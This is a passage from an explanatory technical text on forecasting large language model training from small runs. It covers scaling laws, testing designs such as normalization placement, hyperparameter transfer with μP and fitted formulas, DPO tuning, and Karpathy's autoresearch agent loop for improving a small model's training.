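A method that forecasts scores poorly can still rank training corpora correctly. If it underestimates every corpus's score by 10 points, the order is still right. ARC-Easy had one of the worst forecast errors in the ladder test, but it was among the easiest benchmarks for ranking corpora in DataDecide, where even very small models gave useful results. The ladder test used a single data mix, so it can't show how often such forecasts would pick the better of two mixes.

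## Testing model designs on small models

Developers also use small models to test new designs, such as a different arrangement of layers or a new optimizer. These tests are simpler than tests of training data in one way, because a team can compare designs by validation loss alone. Models that train on the same text and reach the same validation loss tend to get similar benchmark scores. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found this across models of different sizes, training lengths and randomly drawn shapes, although the relationship between loss and score differed between benchmarks. A design that reaches a given loss with less computation therefore tends to reach similar scores with less computation, even on benchmarks whose scores nobody can forecast. The team still has to find out whether the best design for small models is also the best for large ones.

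### A formula for loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The most common one has the same form as the law in the model-ladder test by Bhagia and colleagues:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ.

Here L is the validation loss of a well-tuned model, p is its number of weights and d is the number of tokens it trains on. The irreducible error, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and ι sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra loss from having too little data, and κ sets how fast it shrinks as the data grows. The η in this formula is neither the reduction factor of successive halving nor a learning rate.

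*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for the formula loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ, where p is the number of weights and d is the number of training tokens. The values are ε = 1.69, ζ = 406.4, ι = 0.34, η = 410.7 and κ = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Doubling the weights would lower it by about 0.07, and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.1. Either change doubles the computation, because training takes about 6pd arithmetic operations.

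For a fixed amount of computation c, the lowest loss comes from balancing the two terms:

p ∝ c^(κ/(ι+κ)), d ∝ c^(ι/(ι+κ)), L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)).

With Hoffmann's values, the last exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the computation removes about 30 percent of the loss above ε.

The two best-known studies of scaling laws disagreed about how to balance weights and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that weights should grow much faster than data. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the computation would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase about tenfold in this case. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule trained models that were too large for their data. Later researchers traced the disagreement mainly to choices that matter most in small models,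 such as how to count weights, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each size.

Small runs would hardly have revealed the mistake in Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much computation the rule wastes if Hoffmann's law is correct. By this formula, Kaplan's rule needs 7 percent more computation than the best balance at 10^18 operations, 3.4 times as much at 10^22, and about 18 times as much at 10^24.

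### Why small models seemed unreliable

Such failures led many researchers to distrust scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million weights. Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning usually causes these failures. They trained language models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million weights, on educational web pages. At each size, they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size, warmup length and weight decay. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest. They held the learning rate constant in the main runs and branched off a decay phase at eight points, so each run gave results for eight amounts of data.

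They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested its predictions on larger ones. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too scattered to fit one. A rough law appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256. With all their data, the predictions for models of 268 million weights were typically off by about 0.004 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

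Other choices mattered less. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data halved the squared prediction error, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98 percent, but the law was still recognisable without either step. Six ways of counting a model's weights all gave reasonable laws.

The noisy quadratic model helps explain why so many configurations are necessary. At 4 million weights, Lourie and colleagues could fit it only to the best 7 or 8 percent of configurations. If 8 percent of configurations lie in this region, four random draws have a 28 percent chance of including one. The best of four is therefore usually a poor configuration, and its quality varies by chance from one model size to the next, which hides the smooth curve. With 256 draws, about 20 fall in the region, and the best of them is close to the optimum.

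Larger models are much easier to tune. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million weights to 28.1 percent at 134 million. A team needs 37 random trials at the smaller size, and ten at the larger, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such configuration. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, also fell towards one as models grew, so each extra trial brought the search closer to the optimum. More training data also made good configurations more common but had little effect on γ. Lourie and colleagues caution that these trends might change if the hyperparameters were defined differently, for example by a rule that adjusts the learning rate to the network's width.

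### Many small runs for the price of one large run

If data grows in proportion to model size, the computation per run grows with the square of the size. Lourie and colleagues give these equivalents for one run with 1 billion weights:

| Model size | Runs for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1 |
| 134 million | 64 |
| 34 million | 1,024 |
| 4 million | 65,536 |

Training 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes therefore takes about a third as much computation as training one model with a billion weights. Including the eight decay phases raises this to about 70 percent.

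Parallel search also suits this work because small models need the most trials, and each trial is short and independent of the others. A model with 4 million weights trains in less than an hour on a single chip, so a team with 256 chips could finish all 256 random configurations at that size within the hour. Spreading one run of a billion-weight model over the same chips would give a single result.

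Early stopping would save less compute here than in an ordinary search. Lourie and colleagues check whether the tuning was thorough by comparing the final losses of a random sample with the noisy quadratic model, and a method like ASHA would stop most of those runs before their final losses could be measured.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues applied their method to a question that had taken researchers almost three years to settle. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds an update to its input. Normalization layers keep the numbers that pass through the network in a steady range. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. In 2018 Baevski and Auli moved the normalization to the start of each block, which is called pre-norm. If x is the input and f the calculation inside the block, the two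 versions are

post-norm: Norm(x + f(x))

pre-norm: x + f(Norm(x)).

A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most cases, but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The debate lasted until 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients (the slopes that training follows) at the start of training.

The new test used models with 4, 34 and 134 million weights. It tried 128 random configurations of pre-norm at each size. For post-norm, which was harder to tune, it tried 511, 512 and 128 configurations at the three sizes, respectively. According to the compute table, these runs took as much computation as 4.6 runs of a billion-weight model, or nearly ten with the decay phases included.

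Post-norm caused problems in almost every check. The noisy quadratic model fitted post-norm results, but only over a smaller share of the best configurations. Larger pre-norm models were clearly easier to tune than smaller ones, while many post-norm configurations ended at the same mediocre loss at every size. The scaling law also predicted results at 134 million weights more accurately for pre-norm. At equal loss, the two designs had similar benchmark scores, so comparing them by loss was fair.

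Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested, but the forecast for larger models depended on how Lourie and colleagues fitted the irreducible error, ε. With a separate ε for each design, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead, whereas with a shared ε, pre-norm's lead kept growing.

A good argument for sharing ε is that it is supposed to describe how unpredictable the text is, and both designs trained on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues fitted ε separately for three quite different designs trained on one data set and got values close to 1.9 each time. Even so, Lourie and colleagues base their preference for pre-norm mainly on the measured range and on how hard post-norm was to tune. Some of post-norm's disadvantage may come from incomplete tuning, since it had no extra configurations at 134 million weights. Lourie and colleagues also knew the accepted answer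 before they began, whereas a team running the same test in 2018 could have read the separate fits as a reason to keep post-norm.

### How extrapolation magnifies errors

Two scaling laws can agree closely on small models and still give very different forecasts for large ones. Suppose a design's true losses are 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64 as computation rises tenfold each time. These points fit a law in which ε is 1.00 and the loss above ε shrinks by a fifth at each step. If the search at the largest size narrowly misses the best configuration, the measured loss there might be 1.65 instead of 1.64. The same calculation then gives an ε of 1.20, and the forecast for a million times more computation than the largest run rises from 1.17 to 1.28. An error of 0.01 in one measurement therefore changes the forecast by 0.11.

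Lourie and colleagues saw this when they fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs per size at the four smallest sizes. The laws agreed well near the measured sizes, but their estimates of ε differed wildly. At sizes far beyond the data, the other two terms are close to zero, so comparing two designs mostly means comparing two poor estimates of ε.

The problem remains, in a milder form, even if ε is known. The fit is then a straight line on logarithmic scales. With K equally spaced sizes, an error at size j changes the forecast at size m by the error times

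1/K + 12(j − k)(m − k)/(K(K² − 1)), where k = (K + 1)/2.

In a forecast one step beyond the largest of four model sizes, errors at those sizes are multiplied by −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest to largest, so an error at the largest size carries over in full. If the forecast is five steps beyond the largest size, an error at that size more than doubles.

Lourie and colleagues used this result to calculate how to divide a computing budget between model sizes. If each size needs four times as much computation per run as the one below, the largest should get about 0.8 times as many runs as the second-largest, and so about 3.2 times as much computation. Most of the computation therefore goes to the size closest to the target, even though small models get the most runs. They have not yet tested this plan in an experiment.

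*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) measured typical forecasting errors by fitting more than 1,000 scaling laws to results from 485 published models. The best laws usually missed the target model's loss by about 4 percent, and random variation between identical training runs could reach 3.5 percent. For the billion-weight model in the earlier example, 4 percent of the loss is about 0.10. Lowering the loss that much takes 2.2 times the computation by Hoffmann's formula, so a new design could halve the computation needed for training and its improvement could still be hard to distinguish from a forecasting error.

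Choshen and colleagues found that several small models sometimes predict a large model's performance better than a single medium-sized model does, because the random variation between runs partly cancels out. Lourie and colleagues fixed the random seeds in all their runs, so their low error leaves out some of the variation other teams would encounter.

### Designs that gain more at scale

Researchers often express the value of a design as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computation the old design needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the best loss with computation c is ε + A/c^a for the old design and ε + B/c^b for the new one. If a and b are equal, the multiplier is (A/B)^(1/a) at every scale, and one accurate measurement on small models is enough. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) uses this argument to compare a new design with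 a mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. However, the comparison relies on the paper's assumption that the exponents are equal.

If b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with the old design's computation, in proportion to c^(1 − a/b). Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs, an older design, with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They estimated exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which imply that the transformer's multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. In their experiments, the multiplier was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. They extrapolated it to about 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017.

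Most later improvements to the transformer seemed to have little effect on the scaling exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them, including pre-norm, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. They treat the benefit of these changes as constant across scales, although the small difference in exponents, if real, would raise the multiplier by about 80 percent over a millionfold increase in computation. The full set of changes from the LSTM to a modern transformer gave a multiplier of 7.9 on small models, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

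Extending these results to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance for 3.7, and everything else combined for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain came from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20 times, so a laboratory limited to runs of that size would have seen little of the progress.

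The exact total is very uncertain, because changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves it between 485 and 35,860. Tuning is another weakness. For each type of model, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using only 5 percent of the standard amount of data and keeping the other settings fixed. Lourie and colleagues found no usable law in models of similar size with 16 random configurations. Gundlach and colleagues got smooth curves, but a smooth curve through badly tuned models can have the wrong slope. For example, if their large LSTMs were further from their best settings than the small ones, the LSTM's true exponent would be higher and the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could change the result.

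### Three replies from 2026

In its newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers it plausible that a few designs gain much more at scale. The group objects to extending results from such small models across five orders of magnitude, because the rate at which the advantage grows may itself change with scale. It also argues that better training data probably explains much of the progress.

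*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, argues that the gains depend on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Gundlach's team credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant multiplier of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the multiplier grows with computation, one estimating 7 at 10^22 operations and the other 20 at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2.

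Forethought also points out that larger experiments make these designs easier to discover. A new design is usually badly tuned at first, and it is compared with an old one that researchers have improved for years. Poor tuning can easily hide the new design's advantage if its true multiplier is 1.5 in small models, but if the multiplier is 100 in large models, even a badly tuned version will outperform the old design.

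Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 with up to 10^19 operations per run. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better model recipes gave 3.7, judged by ten fairly easy benchmarks. They warn that the 3.7 figure probably misses much of what model research achieved. Many design changes exist to keep large runs stable or to make long texts practical to process, and small runs have neither problem. They also expect data quality to matter less in large models, which would narrow the difference further.

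They suggest that small tests may miss the value of some changes, such as the placement of normalization layers. Lourie and colleagues detected an advantage for pre-norm in small models, but at some sizes they needed hundreds of configurations to do so, while Patel and Han mainly adjusted the learning rate. How thoroughly a team tunes each design can therefore affect whether a small test reveals an advantage.

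### Advantages that fade

Other designs look best in small models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Optimizers that use whole matrices to adjust each training step, such as Muon and Soap, may be an example. After careful tuning, Wen and colleagues found that these optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer, in models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. They also blame unequal tuning for earlier claims that new optimizers were up to twice as fast.

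Researchers don't agree on whether this decline is unavoidable. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a simplified theory that predicts the advantage should grow with model size. To explain the decline, it suggests that large networks learn internal features that have part of the same effect as the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the gains persist when the optimizer's settings change correctly with model size. If so, part of the apparent decline could come from using the wrong settings in the larger models.

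Such a trend is hard to measure. Under Hoffmann's formula, a multiplier of 1.4 lowers the loss of the billion-weight model in the earlier example by about 0.045, and a multiplier of 1.1 lowers it by about 0.013. Tuning one optimizer slightly worse at one size could create or hide the whole difference.

### Questions that small runs can answer

A large difference in exponents should show up in small models. Between 4 million and 134 million weights, computation per run rises about a thousandfold. If the transformer and LSTM exponents are right, the transformer's multiplier would grow about sevenfold over that range, far more than the chance variation left after careful tuning. Small runs can also show that a design is difficult to tune, and researchers can use them to measure a steady benefit from a changed component if the benefit is large compared with the noise. Lourie and colleagues recommend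 testing a few widely spaced sizes, because closely spaced ones reveal little about the trend.

Small runs are much less useful for testing a design that solves a problem found only in large models, such as instability in very long runs. They also can't rule out that a multiplier that stays steady across small models will change at a larger size. A team can still use small models to reject most candidates and test only the few that remain in larger runs, but it may discard a design that would have overtaken the others at full size.

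## Carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones

The design that works best on small models still needs good hyperparameters at full size, and the values that suited the small models can make a large one fail. Hyperparameter transfer means using values tuned on a small model, directly or through a formula, for a large one. Lourie and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to adjust the network's settings according to its size so that the same basic values stay best at every size. The other is to find the best values at several small sizes and fit a formula to them.

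### Why wide layers need smaller steps

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by a factor of about ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one or made training diverge, meaning the loss grew out of control.

The reason is visible in a single unit of a hidden layer. The unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products:

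y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each either 1 or −1. Before training, the weights are random, so the products of weights and inputs have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum, which is the neuron's output, is typically √n times the size of one weight. Engineers therefore start with weights of size about 1/√n, which gives an output of about 1 at any width.

A training step doesn't cancel in this way. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the step moves all the weights in directions that push y the same way. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. The n small changes add up, and

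change in y ≈ n × learning rate.

For widths of 256 and 4,096, this gives:

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same learning rate | Width 4,096, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Typical starting output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Change in output after one step | 0.26 | 4.1 | 0.26 |

At the same learning rate, one step changes the wide layer's output by four times its original size. Dividing the rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26 times the original size.

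The maximal update parametrization, or μP, makes this kind of correction throughout the network. When the width grows by a factor of m, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by m and their starting weights by √m, as usual. The input layer keeps its learning rate because its number of inputs doesn't grow. In the output layer, μP divides both the learning rate and the starting weights by m. The output layer's starting weights need a larger reduction than √m because training changes the units below in directions that line up with the output weights, so the products of those changes and weights add up too.

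Lowering the learning rate of the whole network enough to suit the hidden layers would leave the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token, almost untrained. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a very wide transformer with one well-tuned learning rate did worse than a μP transformer of the same width.

### Tuning GPT-3 on a model 168 times smaller

Yang and colleagues called their method μTransfer. A team sets up the large model in μP, tunes the hyperparameters on a narrower version of it, and copies them to the large model. They tested it on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The narrower model had a width of 256 and about 40 million weights.

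The search covered 467 random configurations of the proxy, 350 of them trained on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion. About a fifth of the runs diverged. The large model then trained on 300 billion tokens with the chosen values. The search used about 7 percent as much computation as that run.

The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings. It also did about as well on benchmarks as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But some of the improvement may have come from two other differences between the runs. The retrained model mistakenly used a different way of representing word positions, and the transferred model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the lower precision used for the retrained one.

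A smaller test on German–English translation gave a cleaner comparison. Yang and colleagues compared five tuning trials on the full-size model with 64 on a quarter-width version, which took the same computation, and repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for μTransfer. The gap was larger among the less successful searches, with scores of 33.62 and 35.27 at the 25th percentile. Copying the small model's hyperparameters without μP made the full-size model diverge.

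With enough workers, μTransfer has a serial depth of two: one round of proxy runs, then the large run.

The theory covers only width. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that most settings also carry over to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, as long as the proxy isn't too small. The best scale for the starting weights didn't carry over well to deeper networks. They also advised against transferring settings that mainly prevent memorising, such as weight decay, because the right amount depends on the amount of data.

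### Formulas for the learning rate and batch size

The largest study of the second approach is *Predictable Scale*. Its 3,700 training runs took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and processed about 100 trillion tokens in total. For a model with N weights, not counting the embeddings, and D training tokens, the fitted formulas are

learning rate = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 D^0.571.

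Doubling the model size lowers the learning rate by 39 percent, while doubling the data raises the learning rate by 24 percent and the batch size by 49 percent. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens.

The researchers kept this case out of the fit to test the formulas on it. The loss at the predicted settings was within 0.1 percent of the best they found, while formulas from four earlier studies gave losses 0.4 to 1 percent above the best. A 1 percent gap is worth closing because, in the earlier example of a billion-weight model trained on 20 billion tokens, a team would need about 20 percent more computation to make up for it.

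The predictions also stayed within 0.5 percent of the best loss for mixture-of-experts models, and within 0.25 percent when up to 57 percent of the training text was code. The predictions depend more on the training schedule. Many teams lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, so a high peak leaves a high final rate, which hurts the end of training. With that schedule, the best peak was clearly lower than with the fixed, very low final rate used for the formulas. Such choices probably explain some of the disagreement between published formulas.

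The formulas also assume a weight decay of 0.1, which the study never varied. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) tuned weight decay in hundreds of μP models. They used the timescale τ from their study of loss curves, where τ is the batch size divided by the product of learning rate, weight decay and total data.

For a fixed model and amount of data, the best τ stayed the same over a wide range of batch sizes, so doubling the batch size means doubling weight decay. As models trained on more tokens per weight, the best τ fell in proportion to (D/N)^(−0.5). For example, if a team quadruples the data and keeps the model, batch size and learning rate the same, the best τ halves, and so does the weight decay given by the formula. The rule also fitted runs that used about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest ones.

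Tuning weight decay usually worked a little better than tuning the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues tried both at eight batch sizes, tuning one while holding the other fixed. Tuning weight decay gave the lower loss at six of the eight, though the difference was 0.005 or less except at the largest batches.

### How far a larger batch can shorten training

A larger batch lets more chips share each step, so the batch size limits how far extra chips can shorten a single run. Let D₀ be the least data that reaches a given loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that with batch size B, a run needs about

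D₀ (1 + B/B_crit)

tokens to reach the same loss. B_crit, the critical batch size, is the point at which a run needs twice the minimum. Suppose B_crit is 1,000 text sequences. Going from a batch of 1,000 to 4,000 then cuts the number of steps by 38 percent but takes 2.5 times as much data and computation.

The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data and hardly depended on model size. A run with 100 times the data can therefore use a batch about ten times as large with the same proportional waste.

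Bergsma and colleagues also found that the batch size with the lowest loss grows roughly as D^0.4, more slowly than in *Predictable Scale*. For 100 times the data, their rule gives a batch six times as large, compared with 14 times under the other formula. The fixed weight decay in *Predictable Scale* may explain part of the difference. With weight decay fixed, a larger batch is one of the few ways left to keep τ near its best value as the data grows.

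### Depth and training length

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines rules for all of these changes. Its depth rule starts from CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues published earlier that year. Each transformer block adds to its input, so more blocks mean a larger total change. If the depth grows by a factor of m, CompleteP multiplies each block's contribution by m^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. At α = 1, doubling the number of blocks halves what each one adds.

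Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that Dey's team found transfer got worse at α = ½. In their own tests, both ½ and 1 worked, and ½ gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also corrected the rule for one of Adam's minor settings.

Their rule for batch size follows from the noise in training. With small batches, Adam's steps are mostly random, so the weights drift in a random walk. The spread of this walk is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps for the same data, so the learning rate has to rise by a factor of √2 to keep the spread the same. Weight decay rises by the same factor. Training twice as long with the same batch size lowers both settings by a factor of √2. If batch size and data grow by the same factor, neither setting changes.

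For batch size, this agrees with Bergsma and colleagues, since raising both settings by √2 when the batch doubles leaves τ unchanged. But when the amount of data per weight changes, Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep τ constant, while Bergsma and colleagues lower it.

The conflict with *Predictable Scale* is much larger. For a model of fixed size trained on 100 times the data, that paper's formulas raise the learning rate about fourfold. If the batch size grows as the same formulas require, the rules from Mlodozeniec and colleagues lower the learning rate to about 37 percent of its old value. Each team tested its rules on one main training setup, so an engineer planning such a large increase in data should first use a few runs to check whether the learning rate should rise or fall.

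Mlodozeniec and colleagues then used their rules to transfer far more settings than usual. They gave each of 13 component types its own learning rate, weight decay and other values, and adjusted some of these by depth. Random search did badly because almost every run diverged when the ranges were wide, and narrow ranges could leave out the best values. They instead tried random variations close to the best configurations found so far, which requires more rounds of waiting for results than drawing all the configurations at once.

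At 50 million weights, a model with one shared set of hyperparameter values had to train 2.3 times as long to match the result of a model with separate values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then transferred both sets of values, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion weights that used 420 times the computation. With the separate values, the larger model still reached the same loss 27 percent faster. This advantage was considerably smaller, and the researchers don't know whether the transfer rules are imperfect or large models benefit less from separate values.

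### How much of the work weight decay does

In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − (learning rate × weight decay). When μP divides the learning rate by m, the weights also shrink less at each step, unless the team multiplies weight decay by m to compensate. *Tensor Programs V* recommended leaving weight decay unchanged. Several later studies found that learning rates transfer well only when teams multiply weight decay by m, and *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for language models with up to about a billion weights.

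Their explanation starts from the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. Updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, so their size eventually settles. From then on, the relative update is proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay).

If a team makes a network 16 times as wide, the relative updates end up four times smaller without compensation, as they should under μP's theory. Compensation keeps them the same size as in the narrow network. The compensated version transfers better, so the theory must be wrong about how large relative updates should be later in training.

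The mistake is assuming that all n changes push a unit's output the same way. That is true for one training example, but a real step averages over a batch, and the changes that suit other examples affect this one almost at random. This random part dominates when the batch is much larger than the width, as it was in these experiments, where batches held about a million tokens and no layer had more than about 6,000 inputs. Early in training, different examples still pull the weights in similar directions, so μP's assumption roughly holds. But when Kosson and colleagues measured how well updates and weights lined up with the inputs, they found that the dependence on width that μP assumes soon disappeared.

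On this account, μP with compensation mostly acts as an extra warmup. It makes the first updates of a wide network smaller, and weight decay then cancels the reduction. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing μP's scaling and adding a warmup that rises exponentially from 1/m of the usual learning rate. The best learning rate then transferred about as well. A longer linear warmup didn't achieve this, perhaps because it rises too fast at the start.

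There are still good reasons to keep μP. The exponential warmup needed its own tuning and was less stable at high learning rates, and Kosson and colleagues call μP with compensation valid and practical. The early steps can also determine whether a run diverges, as the translation models showed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep μP's learning rates and multiply weight decay by the width ratio, the combination that Kosson and colleagues found to work. The argument is therefore mainly about why transfer works, but it matters in practice for teams that use μP without changing weight decay, and for other optimizers. Kosson and colleagues studied only AdamW, and they expect optimizers such as Muon to avoid much of the problem.

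### When a short run beats a small model

All these rules concern training from scratch. Developers then adjust the trained language model in further stages, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Besides the learning rate, DPO has a setting called β, which controls the balance between fitting those pairs and staying close to the starting model.

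*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports how well settings carry over between five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β, then ranked the combinations by four tests of chat quality. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, and so did those for the three largest, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that ranked high for a small model tended to rank low for a large one.

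DPO with poorly chosen hyperparameters can leave a model weaker than it was before. At 4 billion weights, the best configuration gained 176 points over the starting model on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The worst configuration scored 295 points below the best, which put it 119 points below the starting model.

Settings also did not always carry over to other data. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a second collection of preference pairs, the setting that had done best on the first was still the best of the nine for the smallest model, but the worst for the two largest.

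Short runs of the target model were a better guide than smaller models. After about 30 percent of training, the ranking of configurations on all 11 benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 for 14 billion weights and at least 0.76 for the other sizes. At 4 billion weights, choosing by these early scores found the best of the nine configurations, while copying the winner from the 1.7-billion-weight model gave the worst.

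The individual correlations are uncertain because each compares only nine configurations, with one training run per configuration. At 0.6 billion weights, two AI judges disagreed about the ranking, with a correlation of −0.27. The study also copied hyperparameter values unchanged, without adjusting them by a rule like μP. The best learning rate mostly fell as models grew, so a rule that lowers it might have avoided some of the failures. But no rule based on model size could have corrected for the change of data.

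DPO runs are short enough for a team to tune the target model itself, and Mahadik and colleagues compared five ways of doing so. They simulated the searches by filling in the gaps between their logged runs with four different statistical models. Each search had two workers for as long as eight full runs take, or about 16 full runs of training in total. Random search was the baseline. The table shows how much better the other methods' final choices were, measured in standard deviations of the chat scores and averaged over the five model sizes. An asterisk marks a gain that is unlikely to be chance:

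| How the simulation filled the gaps | Parzen estimator | Quantile regression | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.08* | 0.10* |
| Nearest run | 0.04 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average of 3 nearest | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Average of 5 nearest | 0.09* | 0.16* | 0.02 | 0.06* |

Quantile regression, which Salinas and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the only method with a clear gain in all four simulations. It ran without early stopping here. Salinas and Golebiowski co-wrote both studies. The advantage of ASHA and BOHB depended on how the simulation filled the gaps. All the gains were small, and they were largest for the models with 8 and 14 billion weights and almost absent at 1.7 billion.

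With an eighth of the budget, no method was detectably better than random search, because time usually ran out before the other methods could use any results.

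## AI agents that run many training experiments

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a text editor and a command line. It can read the training code, change any part of it, start a run, look at the result and decide what to try next. Random search, ASHA and the other search methods need someone to list the hyperparameters and their ranges before the search starts. An agent doesn't need that list and can try other changes, such as a new kind of layer, though so far agents have mostly adjusted the usual hyperparameters.

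### Five-minute experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a small project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. It has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the loss, and the agent may not touch it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. A person writes the third, which tells the agent what to do. The agent then works in a loop:

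1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure the validation loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is the lowest so far, and undo it otherwise. Return to step 1.

Because every trial gets the same five minutes, an edit can win by making each training step more useful or by making steps faster.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped. The agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source language model, according to gu-log's summary of his posts, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer version. TheTIME it needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. In a January post that Willison (2026) quotes,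 Karpathy had given this time as 3.04 hours, so earlier work had already saved more than four times as much time as the agent did.

The rule in step 4 can also keep changes that do nothing. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect, so that the measured losses differed only by chance. The first change would then have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting loss, the second a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

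1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.

Twenty changes are clearly more than luck would produce, but a few could still be useless. The 24-layer test is stronger evidence because it measured the changes again on another model. However, it tested them all together, so it can't show which ones mattered.

### Sixteen chips instead of one

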